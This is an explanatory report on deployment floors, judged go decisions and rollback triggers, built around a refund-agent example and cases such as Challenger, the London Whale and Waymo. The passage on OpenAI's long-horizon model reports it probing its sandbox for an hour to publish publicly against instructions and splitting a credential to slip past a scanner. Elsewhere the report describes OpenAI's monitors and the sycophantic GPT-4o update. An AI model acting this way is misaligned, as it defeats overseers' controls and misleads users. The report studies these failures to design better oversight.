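Statisticians who design clinical trials have worked out what happens when people may ignore a stopping rule. Researchers often check a trial's results partway through and stop the trial if the drug looks unlikely to succeed. The cut-off for stopping, called a *futility boundary*, can save a lot of time. Berry Consultants' *ICH E20 draft explanations and reactions group sequential designs* gives the example of a trial of a useless therapy, in which 30% of patients respond with or without it. The trial has a 58.9% chance of stopping for futility at the first look, after 100 patients, and enrols 123 patients on average.

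A futility boundary also prevents some false successes, because a useless drug that starts badly cannot pass by chance later if the trial has already ended. Statisticians can therefore make the final test slightly easier to pass, but this adjustment is valid only if the researchers actually stop the trial when the results cross the boundary.

The same thing can happen in the refund audit. Suppose the firm plans to check 4,200 drafts in two halves and allows one serious error in total, but stops the audit and fails the agent if the first half contains any. An agent with a serious error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 then passes 4.6% of the time, which is within the firm's 5% limit. If a manager persuades the auditors to dismiss a single error in the first half as an odd case and carry on, the agent passes whenever it makes at most one error in all 4,200 drafts, which happens 7.8% of the time.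 The firm can still let managers overrule the halfway stop, but then it has to calculate the chance of passing such an agent as if the stop did not exist, and it needs 4,742 drafts instead of 4,200 to stay within the limit.

The FDA's draft generally recommends non-binding futility rules because the decision to continue a trial is usually not mechanical and may depend on safety data or other results that the rule leaves out. If a binding rule has made the final test easier to pass, a company that continues the trial against the rule no longer controls the rate of false positives, and its results may become hard to interpret.

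This is consistent with binding floors, because a futility boundary mainly saves effort and spares patients a useless treatment, while the test of whether the drug works keeps useless drugs off the market. The draft treats that test more strictly, requiring researchers who want the option of declaring success early to fix the criteria in advance. The refund firm's floor resembles the test of whether the drug works, so it should be binding. The halfway stop resembles a futility boundary, so the firm could reasonably make it an indicator.

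### Pilots who land anyway

Crews can ignore a floor in practice even when the rules make it binding. Airlines require an aircraft to be *stabilised* by a set height before landing, meaning that it is on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with the flaps and landing gear set. If it isn't, company rules require a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. According to Blajev and Curtis's (2017) report to the Flight Safety Foundation, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, 3.5–4% of approaches are unstable, and 95–97% of the crews flying them land anyway.

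In 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 are unstable, and only about 120 of those end in a go-around. If a firm obeyed its deployment floor at the same 3% rate, it would stop 21 of the 700 unsafe expansions that the floor should have prevented.

To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots. They randomly assigned those who had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around from one to recall either the landing or the go-around. On a six-point scale, pilots who recalled going around rated the instability's risk at 4.20 on average, compared with 2.36 for those who recalled landing. The random assignment rules out the explanation that the two groups were different kinds of pilot, but it doesn't show that a low sense of risk made pilots land. The events differed (the go-arounds more often involved wind shear, for instance), and a safe landing may make an approach seem less risky in memory.

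Pilots also had little reason to think that the rule mattered. Those who recalled landing from an unstable approach mostly described the landing as normal, and fewer than half said that their company reprimands pilots for continuing such an approach. Many pilots considered the criteria unrealistic, and they may be partly right. Blajev and Curtis concede that the Foundation's own guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. Go-arounds are also dangerous. Crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits.

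The rule still has some value. The Foundation's study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, concluded that going around could have prevented 83% of them. But just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach, so meeting the criteria did not guarantee a safe landing.

The airlines' monitoring was looser than their rules. Most policies require a go-around when the aircraft exceeds any one limit, but airlines told the researchers that their flight-data systems report an approach only when it exceeds more than one. A US government data-sharing programme counts an approach as unstable only when it exceeds more than two limits. Managers who rely on such data will undercount violations.

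A couple of airlines said off the record that they achieve nearly 100% compliance. Nobody can check how they do it, but if they are right, this floor can hold. Blajev and Curtis recommend revising the criteria so that they make sense to pilots, then enforcing them with compliance targets and a non-punitive follow-up of every unstable landing. They think automated cockpit alerts might help more than anything else.

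The refund firm should correct the test before it enforces the floor. If it enforces a floor that good agents often fail, staff will come to regard that floor the way pilots regard theirs.

### The London Whale

Bank risk limits are easier to enforce than landing rules because the people who check them have hours instead of seconds, but the limits can still fail. In early 2012, traders in the London office of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, built up an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on these trades, known as the London Whale trades.

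*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) found that the office breached its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times between January and April 2012. One of these limits was on *value at risk*, an estimate of how much the bank could lose in a day, leaving aside the worst 5% of days. In January the position helped push the whole bank over its $125 million limit for several days. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million.

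At the end of January the office switched to a new model for calculating value at risk, and its own figure fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their position. They tripled it, from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. JPMorgan's inquiry into the losses later found that a spreadsheet behind the new model divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, as its author had intended. This error probably made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The bank went back to the old model in May.

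In early 2012, another measure projected that the position could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the actual loss. Staff in the office dismissed the figure as garbage.

The JPMorgan case shows that a limit achieves little when the people it constrains can get it raised, change how the bank measures the risk, or carry on after a breach, so in this report's terms JPMorgan's limits were indicators. This is only one case, and people study it because it ended badly. Banks routinely replace risk models, often for good reasons, and JPMorgan's staff had argued that the old one overstated the risk.

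### Four ways a floor slides

In these two cases, people ignored a floor, redefined it, remeasured the quantity it limits, or declared that it didn't apply. Each of these actions needs a different defence.

If someone records the breaches, a firm can tell whether its floor is being ignored. The refund firm can count how many failed audits stopped an expansion. It can also make the floor hard to ignore by giving the auditor control of the agent's payment credentials, so the agent can't issue refunds until it passes the audit.

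People redefine a floor when they change the number or what counts towards it. JPMorgan did this when it raised its limit to $140 million, and the refund firm would do it if it stopped counting the wrong payments it recovered. Some changes are improvements, as a more realistic landing rule might be. AI developers also have both good and bad reasons to revise their thresholds. It helps to ask whether anyone would have proposed the change if the system had passed. Since people rarely answer that honestly, the refund firm applies changes only to later applications, so a manager can't rescue this month's expansion by arguing for a looser definition.

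Remeasuring is harder to spot because the published number stays the same. Suppose the refund firm replaces its human auditors with a cheaper AI checker that catches only half as many serious errors. The agent's measured error rate halves, so the floor becomes twice as loose. The firm should therefore adjust the number whenever it changes the method. Before switching, it can run both methods on the same drafts and set the new number so that the same agents pass and fail. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had its own value-at-risk limit of $95 million. If JPMorgan had halved this limit when the new model halved the reading, the office would still have been in breach, at $66 million against $47.5 million. Anyone who thought the old limit too strict could then have argued openly for a higher one.

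People can get around a floor without changing its number or method by declaring that it doesn't apply to the case at hand. Someone at the refund firm might say that letting the agent pay 500 customers is only a trial, or that a new version is merely a bug fix. The floor's written scope should settle such cases. Where the scope is unclear, the floor should apply, because a wrong exemption could put an unsafe agent in charge of real money, while an unnecessary audit takes a few weeks.

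The most awkward case is a broken test. Suppose the auditors' software confuses dollars with euros and marks 40 correct refunds as errors. It would be silly to keep the agent limited to drafting because of this, and a binding floor doesn't require it, since the firm hasn't run the test it specified. But people may look for faults only after a fail. The firm should list in advance the faults that void an audit, have someone check for them before anyone sees the result, and repeat the whole audit if one is found. This will sometimes void an audit that the agent would have passed.

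Loosening a floor should be slow. The firm doesn't need a fast way to tighten one either, because the head of customer service can always refuse an expansion that meets the current floor.

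## How the judged go decision is made

After the refund agent passes its audit, the head of customer service still has to decide whether to let it pay refunds without staff checks. The audit covered drafts that staff were going to check, so it couldn't reveal hazards that appear only once the agent pays by itself, such as customers learning that a second, angrier message gets them their money. Some of the other evidence is weak. For example, the fraud team may have seen a new trick only twice. The head of customer service also has to weigh the residual risk of up to 50 serious errors a year against the benefit of refunds that arrive in a minute instead of two days.

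The firm needs less evidence for a step it can undo. It can reasonably go ahead on thin evidence and learn from the result if mistakes would do little damage and staff would notice them within hours, but not if a thief could empty an account before anyone looked.

### Who has to prove what

In a hybrid gate, the burden of proof is on the people who want the expansion. They must show that it is acceptably safe, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the decision is no-go. The standard is acceptable safety because nobody can show that an agent will never pay the wrong person.

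The acceptable level of doubt depends on the stakes. Suppose that approving an unsafe expansion does *H* times as much harm as blocking a safe one, and that *p* is the chance that this expansion is unsafe. Approval is the better choice when *pH* < 1 − *p*, which is equivalent to *p* < 1/(1 + *H*). If *H* is 20, *p* has to be below about 4.8%.

In the earlier example of 10,000 proposed expansions, 3.4% of those that passed the floor were unsafe, so a typical one qualifies for a go decision. If a fraud analyst raises a concern that doubles the odds that an expansion is unsafe, the probability rises to 6.6%. The firm should then refuse it, even though it is still 93% likely to be safe.

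If the burden is on the analyst instead, the firm refuses only when someone shows that the expansion is probably unsafe. The concern would then have to multiply the odds that it is unsafe by more than 28. Very few concerns raised shortly before a launch are that strong, so reversing the burden means ignoring most of them. The two rules give the same answer only when *H* is 1, which may be roughly true of a cancer-screening tool whose delay leads to deaths.

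### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between booster segments, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would move too slowly to hold back the hot gas. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F and more soot had got past the main seal than on any other flight, so the engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

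Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, objected. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. The evidence was mixed, since a flight at 75°F had also shown soot. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones.

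Those 24 flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. By the same reasoning as in the refund audit, 24 successes with no failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 12%. None of the flights had O-rings colder than 53°F.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. They came back on the line, called the data inconclusive and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

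The data hadn't changed in those thirty minutes, but Lund went from treating the uncertainty as a reason to wait to treating it as permission to go. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he testified, and he said he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that readiness reviews normally worked the other way round.

NASA's written criteria also affected what its top officials heard. Late that night Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, to report that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters. An advisory launch criterion covered those seas, and Aldrich decided to proceed. Mulloy didn't mention the O-ring dispute, which he considered a problem for his own level to resolve because no criterion covered joint temperature. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, later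 said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. A firm that sends its decision-maker only the results of its listed measures could repeat this mistake, so the file should also include concerns that those measures don't cover.

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) disputes the popular account that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan, a sociologist, began with that account but gave it up after studying NASA's records. The supposed violations she checked had followed NASA's procedures. Managers and engineers had together accepted slightly more O-ring damage after each successful flight, and the engineers who opposed this launch had helped write the earlier risk assessments. She calls this process the "normalization of deviance"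 and considers the launch a mistake rather than misconduct.

Boisjoly complained that her account made the participants sound like puppets, and he had a point, because particular people did choose to demand proof of danger. But Lund's testimony fits her account well. If conscientious people can reverse the burden of proof without noticing, choosing better managers won't be enough. The question has to be written down before the meeting, and it should be "What shows that this is acceptably safe?" rather than "Does anyone object?"

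### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided to launch a model update. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk at length with each new model said that this one "felt" slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding back the update on the strength of these subjective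 impressions alone, but decided to launch because users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and the update passed. The testers then had to justify stopping a model that had good results everywhere else. Those results shouldn't have counted for much against this particular warning. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in a test of what users like. Before setting a good result against a warning, a decision-maker should ask whether the result would have been different if the warning were true.

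The warning may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

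OpenAI could have delayed the launch by a week or two while the testers collected the conversations that bothered them and someone built a test from those. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note. Users would have waited a little longer for a modest improvement. Still, testers may well dislike something about many updates that turn out fine, and this case doesn't show how often that happens, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI should stop a launch whenever a tester feels uneasy.

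Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These promises put the burden of proof back on those who want to launch, but did less about models already in use. Chief executive Sam Altman said the restored version, from March, was also too sycophantic, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it to preserve gains in math, science and coding.

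### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published a much fuller procedure. According to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company reviews its automated driver before releasing safety-relevant software updates, moving into new areas or introducing new vehicles. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria reviewers use.

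| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Design and testing | System safety; cybersecurity; verification that the system meets its requirements |
| Driving | Avoiding collisions that others start; predicted collision rate; blocking traffic; obeying road rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people; situations likely to cause serious injury |
| Known and new problems | Worst plausible effects of bugs; tracking of unresolved risks; monitoring of cars in service |

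Some of the criteria are numerical. For example, analysts predict collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare them with a human benchmark. Other criteria depend on whether staff have finished a process properly.

Each method has an owner, who recommends targets. A Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to pick a target that suits the result. The owners later report on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews their reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board then makes the decision.

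The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the release gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city with less familiar weather. The refund firm could set a similar cap. If it let the agent pay at most 1,000 refunds of up to $50 each, it couldn't lose more than $50,000 even if every payment were wrong. The cap holds however badly the audit has misjudged the agent, so it is especially useful when the evidence is weak.

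Combining the twelve results still requires judgment. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet add up such different risks into one reliable number. They write that no criterion dominates the others and that none has formal priority as a gate, although single events have blocked deployments in the past. So Waymo's published criteria work more like indicators with targets than floors. No published rule forbids the board from approving a car that it expects to injure more people than human drivers do, though the board might never do so. Waymo could add a floor for that one comparison and leave everything else to the board.

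The paper omits the targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict the procedure is. It describes how an experienced company organises a decision but doesn't test whether this works better than a simpler method.

### Making judgment more reliable

A firm can help the decision-maker avoid bad go decisions without reducing the judgment to a formula. Four methods seem worth using, but the evidence for them comes mostly from cases and arithmetic, not from trials comparing decisions made with and without them.

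Reviewers can write down their opinions privately before discussing the case. When Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed. Boisjoly did, but nobody spoke. William Lucas, who ran Marshall, heard the next morning that the two organisations had agreed. He later testified that he would have objected had he known how many engineers opposed the launch. Vaughan counts 15 working engineers on the call and notes that investigators took testimony from only the seven who opposed launching. If her count is right, a private poll could have shown a nearly even split, which is less dramatic than the usual story but still far from agreement.

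A simple calculation shows how much silence can cost. Suppose that five reviewers each have a 40% chance of noticing a hidden danger. If they all write down what they noticed, the chance that at least one mentions it is 92%. If each of them would contradict a confident boss only a quarter of the time, it falls to 41%. Private opinions also produce false alarms, though. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of raising a mistaken concern, 41% of safe expansions will attract at least one. The decision-maker should therefore have to answer each concern, but a single concern shouldn't automatically stop the expansion. (Who may veto is a separate matter.)

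The team can also write a *safety case*, which states why the expansion is acceptably safe and ties each claim to evidence. For example, a colleague can check the claim that fraudsters cannot take more than $2,000 in a day because the bank blocks further payments. At Waymo, safety experts who didn't develop or run the approval methods wrote the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Favarò and colleagues say this separation reduces confirmation bias, but they give no measurements.

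The Challenger launch decision shows the risk of relying on a document. Thiokol's managers reasoned that the main O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the backup would seal if the main one failed. Boisjoly had argued that evening that the backup might not seal in the cold. One of the managers signed a written recommendation to launch, and Lucas cited it as a reason for not passing the concern on to more senior officials. The safety case should therefore include the strongest objection, in the objector's own words.

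The decision-maker can also forecast the harm. The head of customer service might write, "I am 90% confident that we will see fewer than five serious errors in the first 10,000 refunds." Favarò and colleagues describe a similar check at Waymo, where staff compare the cars' performance on the road with the predictions that supported the approval. A forecast shows how much harm the decision-maker is accepting, and colleagues can't later pretend that everyone expected the damage.

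Judging the forecaster takes longer. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time has only about a 4% chance of being wrong five or more times in 20. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time has a 76% chance of missing that often. So 20 forecasts usually expose serious overconfidence, but a firm that makes one such decision a month needs almost two years to collect them. For rare disasters, there will never be enough outcomes to score.

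Finally, a named person should make the decision. The cases here offer little evidence that this makes people more careful, though it ought to, since nobody can later blame "the committee". Named officials signed NASA's reviews at every level, but those at the top didn't know about the argument below them. The decision-maker should therefore sign both the approval and a list of the objections they have read. They should also have a single role. Lund was responsible for the engineering when Mason asked him to think like a manager, and after that nobody in the final discussion was speaking as an engineer.

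### Does judgment let sliding back in?

Someone might object that the O-ring standard weakened through this kind of expert judgment. The Presidential Commission found that NASA and Thiokol managers first didn't see that the joint was faulty, then didn't fix it, and finally accepted the danger as part of flying. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring erosion, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Vaughan explains that a waiver at NASA was a signed document that followed an extra review, not a way of ignoring the rule. That makes the objection stronger, because careful reviews didn't stop the standard from weakening.

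The objection is right that judgment can become more lenient, but in a hybrid gate the judge still can't approve anything that fails the floor. In the example of 10,000 expansions, a judge who approved everything that passed the floor would let through 300 unsafe ones instead of 60. This is a serious loss, but the firm is no worse protected than it would be with the floor alone. NASA had no floor for joint temperature, so once the managers' judgment failed, nothing else stopped the launch.

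The firm loses this protection if it sets a loose floor because it expects the judge to reject the bad deployments that get through. It should set the floor strictly enough that it could tolerate the results even if the judge approved every deployment that cleared it.

The firm can also slow the drift in its judgment by comparing each request with the original standard instead of the last approval. If it first approved the refund agent when new accounts made 10% of claims, and later accepted 12% and then 14%, a request at 16% looks like another small step, though it is six percentage points above the original. The decision-maker needs to see all the earlier figures, which summaries tend to leave out. According to Vaughan, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level of NASA's flight reviews had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

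## Rollback triggers agreed in advance

The head of customer service may approve the refund agent on good evidence and still be wrong. The firm would learn this only from refunds the agent has already paid, so it also has a rollback trigger.

A trigger may use the same error count as the floor, but it applies to live payments, after people have come to depend on the agent. By then, customers expect their money within a minute, and the staff who used to check drafts have moved to other work.

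That dependence can make a rollback impossible. Suppose the shop has grown and the agent now pays 10,000 refunds a week. At a minute per draft, checking them all takes about 167 hours a week, which is full-time work for four or five people. If those people have left, the firm can't go back to having staff check the agent's drafts, whatever its trigger requires. It has to keep enough trained staff and occasionally practise the switch. The system it goes back to must also be good, unlike the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored.

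### Six errors in a week

The firm's original trigger, three confirmed serious errors within any 1,000 refunds, is good at catching bursts, such as a fraud ring using one trick all afternoon, but often misses a smaller, sustained rise. If the agent starts making 8 serious errors per 10,000 refunds, a given batch of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of containing three or more. The firm therefore adds a second trigger based on the weekly count.

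The agent normally makes 2 serious errors in a week's 10,000 refunds. If errors are independent and all come to light within the week, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* errors is e^(−λ)λᵏ/*k*!, where λ is the average. The trigger fires at 6 or more errors, which happens by chance in 1.7% of weeks when λ = 2. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is therefore 1 − 0.9834⁵², or about 58%. If the agent gets worse and λ rises to 8, the trigger has an 81% chance of firing in the first week.

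| Errors in a week that fire the trigger | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of firing in the first week if the average rises to 8 | Average wait if it rises only to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Over 99% | 96% | 1.8 weeks |
| 5 | 94% | 90% | 2.7 weeks |
| 6 | 58% | 81% | 4.7 weeks |
| 7 | 21% | 69% | 9 weeks |
| 8 | 6% | 55% | 20 weeks |

The rollback trigger is deliberately set below the floor's limit of 10 errors in 10,000. The head of customer service approved an agent that made about 2, and a jump to 6 suggests that the agent, its customers or the people attacking it have changed.

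The case for rolling back is that nobody yet knows why the count of wrong payments rose. A software bug might keep it at 8, but a fraudster who has found a trick may sell it to others, and then next week's count could be 80. The current count alone doesn't justify a rollback, because going back to drafting costs about $8,300 a week in staff time, while six extra wrong payments of up to $200 each cost at most $1,200.

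A firm that finds this unlikely could raise the threshold or make the response smaller. For example, the trigger could cut the agent's limit from $200 to $50, or send only claims from new accounts back to staff. False alarms would then cause less disruption, so the firm could accept more of them in order to catch real problems sooner.

### Harms that arrive late or rarely

Some serious errors take more than a week to come to light. If customers notice a wrong payment only when a bank statement arrives four weeks later, an agent whose average has risen to 8 serious errors a week will make 32 before the count starts to rise.

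Auditors can get an earlier reading by checking a random sample of refunds as the agent pays them. At three minutes each, checking all 10,000 would cost $25,000 a week, far more than having staff approve the drafts, so suppose they check 1,000. A trigger that fires at two errors in the sample gives false alarms in 1.8% of weeks, nearly the same rate as before, but it catches a rise to 8 in the first week only 19% of the time, down from 81%. Checking fewer refunds saves money but usually delays detection, and the firm should estimate that delay before it relies on the trigger.

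For small but lasting rises, a longer window works better than a lower threshold. Suppose a trigger fires when the firm counts 15 errors in four weeks. If the weekly average doubles to 4, this trigger fires within the four weeks 63% of the time. The weekly trigger fires 62% of the time over the same period, but it gives a false alarm in 6.5% of four-week periods, against 1.7% for the four-week trigger. The four-week trigger may react too late to a sudden jump, so the firm needs both.

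A trigger that counts cases of a very rare harm fires too late. Suppose the agent sends one customer's bank details to another about once in two years. If a fault makes this ten times as common, it will happen about every ten weeks. Even a trigger that fires at the first case will take ten weeks on average, and by then a customer's details have leaked. The firm has to count something more frequent that tends to come before the harm, such as how often the access controls block the agent from opening another customer's record. The firm can only guess whether blocked attempts rise before leaks until it has seen some of both.

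A slow decline can also go undetected if the firm keeps updating its baseline. Suppose the trigger is three times the previous quarter's average error rate. If an agent drifts from 2 errors a week to 3, its trigger rises from 6 to 9. As with approvals, the firm should keep comparing against the original baseline.

### A failure that nobody had thought to count

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in 2026 the company gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, the same one that had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

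In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, then found one and published its work.

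In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the computers that graded them. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so that the full credential never appeared in the code the scanner checked. It described this openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

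OpenAI's tests before deployment had covered none of this, and the company paused access. The company's account of the pause includes no predetermined condition that required it. Such a condition would have been hard to write, since very few people would have thought to count split credentials. Triggers therefore can't replace people who watch the system and have the authority to stop it. Human oversight worked here partly because access was limited and staff were looking for problems. A team with a launch date and a million customers might have dismissed the same behaviour more easily.

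The pause also couldn't undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the model's method, and six later record entries cited it. In this case the leak was a useful trick for training small models, but a rollback would have come just as late if a password had been stolen.

### What happens if nobody acts

Triggers differ most in what happens when nobody acts. With an *automatic* trigger, the agent loses its power to pay refunds as soon as the count reaches 6. With a *presumptive* trigger, people have a fixed time to show that the alarm is false, and the rollback follows if they don't. Some companies also have alarms that only prompt a meeting, like the red flags in Cooper's product-development method. If that meeting reaches no decision, the agent keeps paying refunds. In this report's terms, such an alarm is an indicator because it doesn't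 reverse anything.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a presumptive trigger in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post that also announced a temporary pause in some of the company's training. OpenAI says automated monitors watch for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

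The word "conclusively" means that doubt leads to a pause, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as a gate should. "Expected" is weaker, and the post doesn't specify what follows if a team lets the activity continue. The teams that judge the alert include the researchers whose work would stop. The post gives no count of alerts, pauses or alerts that teams cleared, so outsiders can't tell how the rule works in practice.

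Although half an hour is little time for a committee, a model may be able to do a lot in it. OpenAI has a separate target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. If both periods run in full, an hour passes before anyone has to stop anything, which is about how long the long-running model needed to get out of the sandbox. For that model, OpenAI built a faster arrangement in which a monitor can pause a session by itself and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. The weakness of this arrangement is that the user presumably wants the result.

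OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models above a certain capability use tools. For Astra, a model that OpenAI thinks may have critical cyber capabilities, it covers every use with tools.

The main advantage of a presumptive trigger is that it can be more sensitive. Suppose the refund firm lowers its weekly threshold to 5 and gives the auditor one day to show that an alarm is false. The firm would then average 2.7 false alarms a year. If the auditor shows that three-quarters of these are false, the firm would make 0.7 needless rollbacks a year, slightly fewer than the 0.9 that the automatic trigger at 6 would cause. The presumptive trigger would also catch a rise to 8 in the first week 90% of the time, compared with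 81% for the automatic trigger.

But the auditor will sometimes clear a real alarm. If this happens one time in ten, the 90% falls back to 81% and the firm has gained almost nothing in safety. So a presumptive trigger is a good choice only where someone can quickly check a fact that separates real alarms from false ones. For instance, if all five wrong payments went to accounts at the same bank, bad luck is a poor explanation. Without such a check, people will clear alarms because they hope the alarms are false, so an automatic trigger is safer.

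### Do people keep to a stopping rule?

Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied a similar question for decades, mostly by giving people a failing project and watching whether they abandon it. Simonson and Staw (1992) had participants invest in a product, told them it was doing badly, and asked how much more they wanted to invest. They compared several remedies, including setting minimum targets beforehand, below which the policy would change, and judging people on how they decided instead of on the outcome. Both of these reduced further investment.

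The second result now looks doubtful. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) failed to reproduce it, although their first experiment copied the original as closely as they could. They didn't retest the minimum targets, the part that resembles a rollback trigger.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) provides better evidence on triggers. Its subjects were senior executives, rather than the students used in most experiments in this field, and they had to decide whether to continue with a new product after its launch had gone badly. The executives showed a strong tendency to carry on, and the study tested five ways of reducing it. Giving them better information did little, as did asking them to commit at launch to a stopping rule they wrote themselves. The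 two most effective remedies were committing them to a prewritten rule and bringing in a new person to make the stopping decision.

The difference between the two kinds of rule suggests that, at the refund firm, the auditor or the board should set the trigger and the head of customer service should only accept it. Perhaps the difference arises because executives who write their own rule choose a lenient one or feel free to revise it.

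Managers who accept a rule may still not follow it. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of the managers in the 1997 study continued, depending on the condition, while all 20 academic experts who saw the same financial figures would have stopped. If this range includes the managers who had accepted a ready-made rule, at least 45% of them ignored it. However, the article also reports that 27 of the 41 managers in the control condition, who had no special help, stopped. Only 34% of that group would then have continued, which is outside the range. The share of managers who broke the rule is therefore uncertain, though it was probably large.

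The 2006 experiment helps explain why a new decision-maker is useful. Participants, mostly MBA students, read about a company that could spend $2.5 million on launching an improved truck valve. Some made the launch decision themselves, with a fast track to senior management if it went well. The others only gave anonymous estimates to a boss, who made the decision, and they then supposedly spent two years on an unrelated project. All later learned that the valve had won a much smaller market share than expected because of a production fault that nobody could fix. Selling the equipment would clearly bring in more than carrying on.

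Of the 130 participants in the analysis, 68 carried on despite the bad news. People who had made the launch decision were more likely to do so, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about the product's prospects. Early optimism drove the decision and coloured how people read the bad news. On this evidence, a colleague who left the launch meetings enthusiastic is a poor choice to judge the rollback, even if somebody else approved the launch.

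Findings in the wider literature are mixed. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the idea of separating the first decision from later ones in a working organisation and found only conditional support for it. *Escalation Bias* made seven comparisons with 365 subjects making advertising and product-design decisions, and found little evidence that people favour failing projects. So not every manager will persist with a failing agent. But a trigger does little harm when managers would have stopped anyway, and the experiment with senior executives and a failing launch is the closest to the firm's situation.

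### Germany's emergency brake

Governments can also agree on a trigger and then hesitate to use it. In March 2021, as they relaxed Covid restrictions, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the premiers of Germany's 16 states agreed on an "emergency brake". If the seven-day total of new infections in a state or region stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row, the earlier restrictions would return. The written agreement, published by the state of Lower Saxony (Niedersachsen, 2021), set their return for the second working day after that.

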